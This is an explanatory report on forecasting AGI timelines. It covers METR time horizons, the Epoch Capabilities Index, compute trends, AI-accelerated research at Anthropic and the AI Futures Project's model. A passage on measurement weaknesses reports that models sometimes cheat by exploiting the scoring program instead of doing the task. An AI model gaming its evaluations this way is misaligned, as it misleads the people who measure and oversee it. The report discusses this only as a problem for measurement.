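Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun's company benefits if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end, and Marcus has spent years arguing that they are unreliable. That doesn't make either of them wrong. LeCun's argument about world models would be just as good or bad if he had no company, so it makes more sense to examine the argument than to discount it. When someone gives only a date, readers can judge it only by that person's record and motives.

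The number of independent opinions also matters. In November 2026 several people known for their work on AI risk gave alarming short-term warnings within a few weeks, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that the "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones describes their circle as a small world in which two of the people it quotes, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Several warnings from people who talk to one another and have read the same METR report are weaker evidence than the same number from people who reached their conclusions separately.

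Comparing people's shorter-range predictions doesn't yet settle whose dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. One reason is that forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. A forecaster can hold that view without expecting benchmark scores to rise more slowly if they think high scores are weaker evidence of progress towards AGI.

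## Extrapolating from measured trends

Forecasters who don't want to rely on opinion can extend a measured trend. They need a current value, a growth rate and a target, and people who do this for AGI disagree about all three. The trend they use most is METR's time horizon. It measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans.

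### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks don't last long enough to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the top of each test, and that scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. METR avoids this problem by rating each task by how long a person takes to do it. This puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale, so METR can compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs.

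METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. A model then attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools.

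METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $P$ is one half when $t = h$, and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $P$ is 0.8. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These horizons give a $k$ of about 0.585, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

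The same curve would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but this figure isn't reliable because it extends the curve far beyond what the tasks can support. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish these several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task, because success also depends on the kind of task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

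Task length still predicts success well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that models have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. This is close to Ogorodnikov's point about accumulating errors.

### From a horizon to a date

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. They measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The later peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The table gives rounded figures from Timothy Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), plus the result for Claude Mythos Preview relayed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

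| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

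where $D$ is the doubling time. A common target is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. From 16 hours, that takes $\log_2(167/16)$, or about 3.4 doublings.

The doubling time depends on which years are included. METR (2026) calculated 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Another common figure is four months, cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with eightfold at four months and 17-fold at 89 days.

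METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The next table shows how many months the model's successors would need to reach 167 hours, starting from 8.5, 16 or 55 hours, or from an estimated 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at 89 days | Months at 4 months | Months at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours (50% success) | 1.6 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
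| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 22 |
| 8.5 hours (50% success) | 4.3 | 13 | 17 | 28 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 37 |

The months are counted from early 2026, so the middle estimate of 13.5 months falls in spring 2027. The other estimates for 50% success range from summer 2026, which has passed, to the middle of 2028. At 80% success, the four-month doubling time gives early 2028 and the longest doubling time gives spring 2029. Anyone who quotes a single date from this method should state the doubling time and success rate behind it.

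The same calculation in March 2025, with a 50-minute horizon and a seven-month doubling time, gave a date of about September 2029. Many readers took the study as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, as Second Thoughts complained at the time, although little of the study was about AGI. The calculated date is now about two years earlier, mainly because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend.

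METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It hasn't fitted an S-curve, which eventually levels off, because the data showed no slowdown and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Small errors in the data could therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The good fit is a reason to expect a few more doublings, but it doesn't show where they will stop.

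### Weak points in the measurements

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. It already described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. Timothy Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

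METR's November update helps with this by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. But the problem is getting worse, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the title of their METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Long tasks are also expensive to time, since METR has to pay several skilled people to work for days or weeks to get one reliable number.

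Changing the tasks can change the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

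Models also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, then has several people review them and decide how to score them. Because there are so few long tasks, these decisions can change the result. Suppose a model passes six of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks but cheats on two of those six. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts and 40% if it doesn't, so its 50% horizon could be above or below 16 hours. A strict rule against cheating can also be unfair. Metavert reports that in January 2026 researchers found that some agents had lost credit for aiming at a stated score threshold, even though they had followed the instructions.

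The times people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to account for people's failed attempts and for tasks with few or no times from successful attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

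The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon were 2.3 times too high, a date based on a four-month doubling time would be about five months too early. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would also change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would underestimate how long those tasks usually take. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

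Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

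The acceleration in the horizon's growth probably isn't just noise or an effect of the easy range, though its size is very uncertain. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months as it rose from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Even at 5 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, the second figure is 4.8 months. The easy range could have made early progress look faster than it was, because it covers most of the climb from GPT-4 to o1, yet progress was faster after o1, where each step should have been harder.

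### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader than METR's horizon. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Scores are then comparable even between models that haven't taken all the same tests, much as chess ratings are comparable between players who have never met. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

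Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The periods and data differ, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that the rise has accelerated.

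Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule for converting the index to time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to the four-month figure, but they don't confirm it independently, because the rule comes from METR's measurements.

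The index is still useful as a check on single results. When METR's figure for Mythos Preview caused widespread alarm in May, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the existing ECI trend. A model can improve greatly at software tasks while making only ordinary progress across a wider range of tests.

Neither measure has a point marked AGI, and a month of work is just a round number that people find easy to imagine. To mark AGI on either measure, someone would need to know what score corresponds to being able to do most or all human cognitive tasks, and people don't agree that any existing model can do them. Chen and his co-authors would put the mark below models that already exist, while Hassabis would put it above all of them.

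To say how fast AI is improving, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, because a small rise in a score can reflect a large improvement in usefulness, and a large rise can reflect a small one. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

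That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI as such is "twice as capable" or is improving "exponentially". It is a weaker objection to narrower forecasts. A forecaster can predict when a model will finish half of METR's month-long tasks as long as the relationship between date and score continues, whatever the score means. The difficulty arises when the forecaster uses that prediction to forecast AGI.

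### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the graph almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself lists: a model doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and few of the tasks punish a single mistake severely. He also calls METR's sample of human workers tiny and biased.

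METR concedes that its time-horizon measurements have limits. It says its human times are like those of a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project, so an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the overall quality of the work than when automatic tests scored it. Horizons would probably vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

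METR disputes that the trend applies only to software. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels. If that holds generally, the test tasks' lack of realism makes the projected date later but doesn't make the trend irrelevant. If models' horizons are 100 times shorter on some kind of work, that work would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. But if models improve more slowly on messy work than on clean work, the delay grows every year.

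Marcus's complaint about reliability raises the same issue. A graph of 50% success doesn't show that a model does anything dependably, and he notes that the 80% version looks less ominous. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates and that it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays reaching a given horizon by about ten months at four months per doubling, as the table above shows. METR's reply is reasonable for 80% but weaker for the much higher reliability that unchecked work needs, because nobody has measured horizons at that level.

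The November update provides some evidence about judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Both results fit the ARC Prize Foundation's explanation that models do best where training gives them exact feedback, which is hard to provide for tasks like choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

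These results show a gap, but they can't show how fast it is closing until METR repeats the tests on later models. The best evidence from ordinary office work is similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

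### What OpenAI and Google found inside their companies

Naam's November 2026 article compares the benchmark trends with records of how AI companies use their own models. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, which it extended in November. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a similar chart for a single period. From these data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

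Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons that he projects from ECI scores. The projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively. Projections from the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than any of these projections.

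The comparison has become popular with people who doubt the early AGI dates. Hanania uses it in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had predicted very short timelines by extrapolating from METR's time horizons, the ECI and another benchmark.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at research tasks given to them by the company's staff, grouped by OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

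Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives rough time horizons. The table is based on a separate fit for each month, with the two groups counted as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

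The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's 16 minutes, although he adjusted the data and this calculation doesn't. The calculation also supports his claim that the 80% horizon grew slowly, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so whether real work is following the benchmark trend depends largely on which success rate one chooses. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the task lengths in the data, so the difference between the 50% and 80% results is more informative than either exact figure.

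Part of Naam's 33-fold gap arises because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person in its own research work. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. At a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to about threefold, or about seven months.

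His benchmark figures are also projections from a rule of thumb, not measurements of the current models. However, he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, which makes his comparison more favorable to AI than the raw data are.

The growth rates are harder to compare because METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's employees give different models different tasks. iXBT reports that OpenAI warned employees may have changed what they assign as the models improved. Success rates would understate progress if employees started giving agents harder work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit the agents.

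The mix of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A month with more monitoring would show a higher success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Since agents fall just short of 80% overall even on monitoring, their 80% horizon for all the work combined is bound to be short.

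Naam's comparison is a fair warning against reading benchmark hours as working hours. A forecaster who assumes that a nine-hour benchmark horizon means AI can reliably do a nine-hour job at OpenAI is badly wrong. The comparison is much weaker as evidence that progress has slowed, because the claim about growth rests on a few months at one company. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Google has published data for only one period.

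### Compute, money and power

Before anyone had a long series of capability measurements, some forecasters extrapolated computing power. The best-known attempt was the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to the computation done over all of evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The comparisons gave estimates that differed by more than a dozen orders of magnitude, so her forecast depended heavily on how much weight she gave each one.

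Forecasters now rely more on measured capabilities, but it still matters whether developers can afford to keep scaling, because the trends in this section come from a period when inputs grew very rapidly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of the largest training runs was more than doubling each year and their power demand was roughly doubling. If power demand doubles every year, a training run that needs 200 megawatts is followed three years later by one that needs 1.6 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

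Running the models is getting expensive too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. If use kept growing at that monthly rate for a year, it would reach about $780,000 a day per researcher. OpenAI pays less than list price, but no company could keep this up for long, so spending on agents has to grow more slowly at some point.

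Some of the recent speed-up may depend on this spending. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, progress there would slow when investors stopped increasing their funding, even if researchers had as many good ideas as before.

A more specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up because developers could expand this stage with little extra computing while it was small, and predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once it takes a sizable share of computing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing for a training run, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total, but if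 it uses half, the same expansion multiplies the total by 5.5.

The philosopher Toby Ord also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that reinforcement learning needs far more additional computation than earlier methods to produce the same improvement. He thinks much of its benefit comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which costs money each time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

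The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI's index was still rising by 16.4 points a year in the period up to November 2026, and METR found in its November update that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Developers can also get more from the same hardware through better algorithms. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. AI may also help find improvements. According to Mother Jones, METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI models. This evidence counts against predictions of a clear slowdown in 2026, but it doesn't refute Ord, whose forecast is for 2027 and later.

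A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in early 2026. If it doubled every four months for a year and every eight months after that, it would reach a month of work around the end of 2028, about 11 months later than without the slowdown. It would reach a year of work, about 2,000 hours, in the first half of 2031 instead of the first half of 2029.

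## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The projections so far assume that progress continues at a constant rate or slows. It could also accelerate, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI, and the better AI that results could speed up research further. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about when it starts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for AI that designs its own successor without human help. Others use it once AI noticeably speeds up human researchers.

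### Whether the feedback grows or fades

Easy discoveries usually come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research capacity faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If $r$ is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, and progress slows unless developers keep adding chips. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Forecasters call the case where $r$ is above 1 a "software-only singularity", because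 progress would keep accelerating without new hardware.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the parts it can't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go. If 40% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project runs only 2.2 times as fast, and it could run at most 2.5 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly.

Experiments are a likely bottleneck because they use the same scarce chips as everything else an AI company does. Ten times as many researchers can't run ten times as many experiments on the same hardware. Researchers with better judgement pick more informative experiments, so they learn more from the same chips. In its August forecast, the AI Futures Project treated this judgement, which it calls research taste, as a major variable. Eli Lifland's central assumption was that the best researchers'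 taste is worth about four times a median researcher's.

The evidence on AI's own judgement is mixed. The project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. AI did badly on METR's more open-ended tests of judgement.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Companies can count code more easily than discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

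Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much eight times as much code increases research output. One standard economic model treats research as a product of coding and other work, each with a fixed share. If coding's share is a third, eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^{1/3}$, or 2. Kwa tried several models, and researchers' output more than doubled in all of them. He assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is a strong assumption for code written by AI. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

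Asking staff directly gives much higher numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average speed-up of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make the AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a speed-up of about 12 times in informal Slack polls.

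Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up staff wouldn't measure how much it speeds up progress. Suppose half of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, and half from better methods. Suppose also that the rate of finding better methods grows only with the square root of researchers' output, because experiments share a limited supply of chips. The table shows the results under these assumptions.

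| Researchers' output | Rate of finding better methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The assumptions are only illustrative, but they show why Lifland and his co-authors insist that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. They also show that staff claims of twelvefold gains could, in principle, be consistent with progress being only twice as fast.

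### What METR found at Anthropic

Measuring progress itself requires looking at the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look any outsider has taken. METR worked at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it could examine. The list included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D met METR often and did some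 of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information because it was too sensitive.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company therefore made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate. The newest scores are from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

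METR's overall estimate, which draws on more than the index, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project hold this view, but some still disagree, according to METR's text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. They had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because with diminishing returns and so much progress depending on computing power, a large acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input.

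METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, "perhaps ≈80%", although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. That would mean AI's share has grown over the year.

METR heard that AI contributed mostly by assisting people and less through autonomous work, with some signs that this would soon change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A forecast of full automation therefore has to assume that AI will learn to make those contributions on its own.

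METR also looked for limits that might stop progress within the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This finding matters more for a forecast than the doubling does, because a bottleneck could end the acceleration. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its assessment.

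Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi points out that the cuts included the bottleneck analysis. METR kept the right to say when a conclusion depended on missing evidence, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to take the most important claims on trust.

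METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before because its tests had stopped registering improvements. METR examined a private version of the report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

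METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's conclusion that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the report, went further, saying Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

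### From 1.9 to 1.7

Forecasters want to know how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because that is the part that could feed on itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. If AI causes 80% of the increase, its contribution alone would raise the old rate to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7 from METR's estimates. Dividing the credit as if the causes multiply instead of add gives $1.9^{0.8}$, or 1.67. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8 by addition and 1.74 by multiplication. The result therefore depends heavily on the inputs and hardly at all on the choice of method.

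| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if it causes 50% | AI's contribution if it causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

Everything in the table is consistent with METR's stated uncertainty. At 1.15, AI speeds up progress modestly, while at 2.6 it would account for more than half of Anthropic's progress.

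Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model also gave a figure of 1.7, but for the total acceleration from all causes. Infobae explains that METR's total is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project models the route to advanced AI in three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself with little human help. The project runs many simulations with different assumptions, such as the speed of software progress, and uses the spread of results to estimate a probability for each year.

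The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, which exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other two are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to human researchers, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only TED-AI qualifies as AGI, and it goes well beyond most definitions of AGI.

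The project originally estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August it added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It preferred uplift because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all.

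Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were that the uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 was required. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give autumn 2027. Kokotajlo used the longer time partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

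The group's August forecasts predicted only slightly earlier dates than its April forecasts, and the forecasters remained cautious about the model. Brendan Halstead's simulations, for example, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

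The November forecast is much earlier, with SAR likely in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's simulations had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The authors calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the schedule in their *AI 2027* scenario.

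They used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | What it does | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
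| Uplift per ECI point | Assumes that each further point on the index brings a larger gain in uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Calculates how fast AI improves if software alone can sustain the feedback | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's results | February 2027 (median) |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. For uplift per ECI point, using the uplift that staff report gives December, and assuming that AI wasn't helping meaningfully a year earlier gives July.

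The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. Self-reports could make the labour-uplift date too early, as the authors acknowledge. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, with SAR some time before that, but only by assuming $r$ is above 1, which is one of the main points in dispute.

The filtered model, which gives the earliest date, keeps only the existing simulation runs in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. In these runs, AI usually has the research taste of a median human researcher by September, and automation speeds up later progress. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made SAR come later, because the runs that fit both figures grow more slowly than is typical of those that fit only the November figure.

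Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new data, but the authors had considered the surviving runs very unlikely. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may be wrong, and its unlikely runs may then be a bad guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the error in their assumptions and modelling but couldn't reach firm conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

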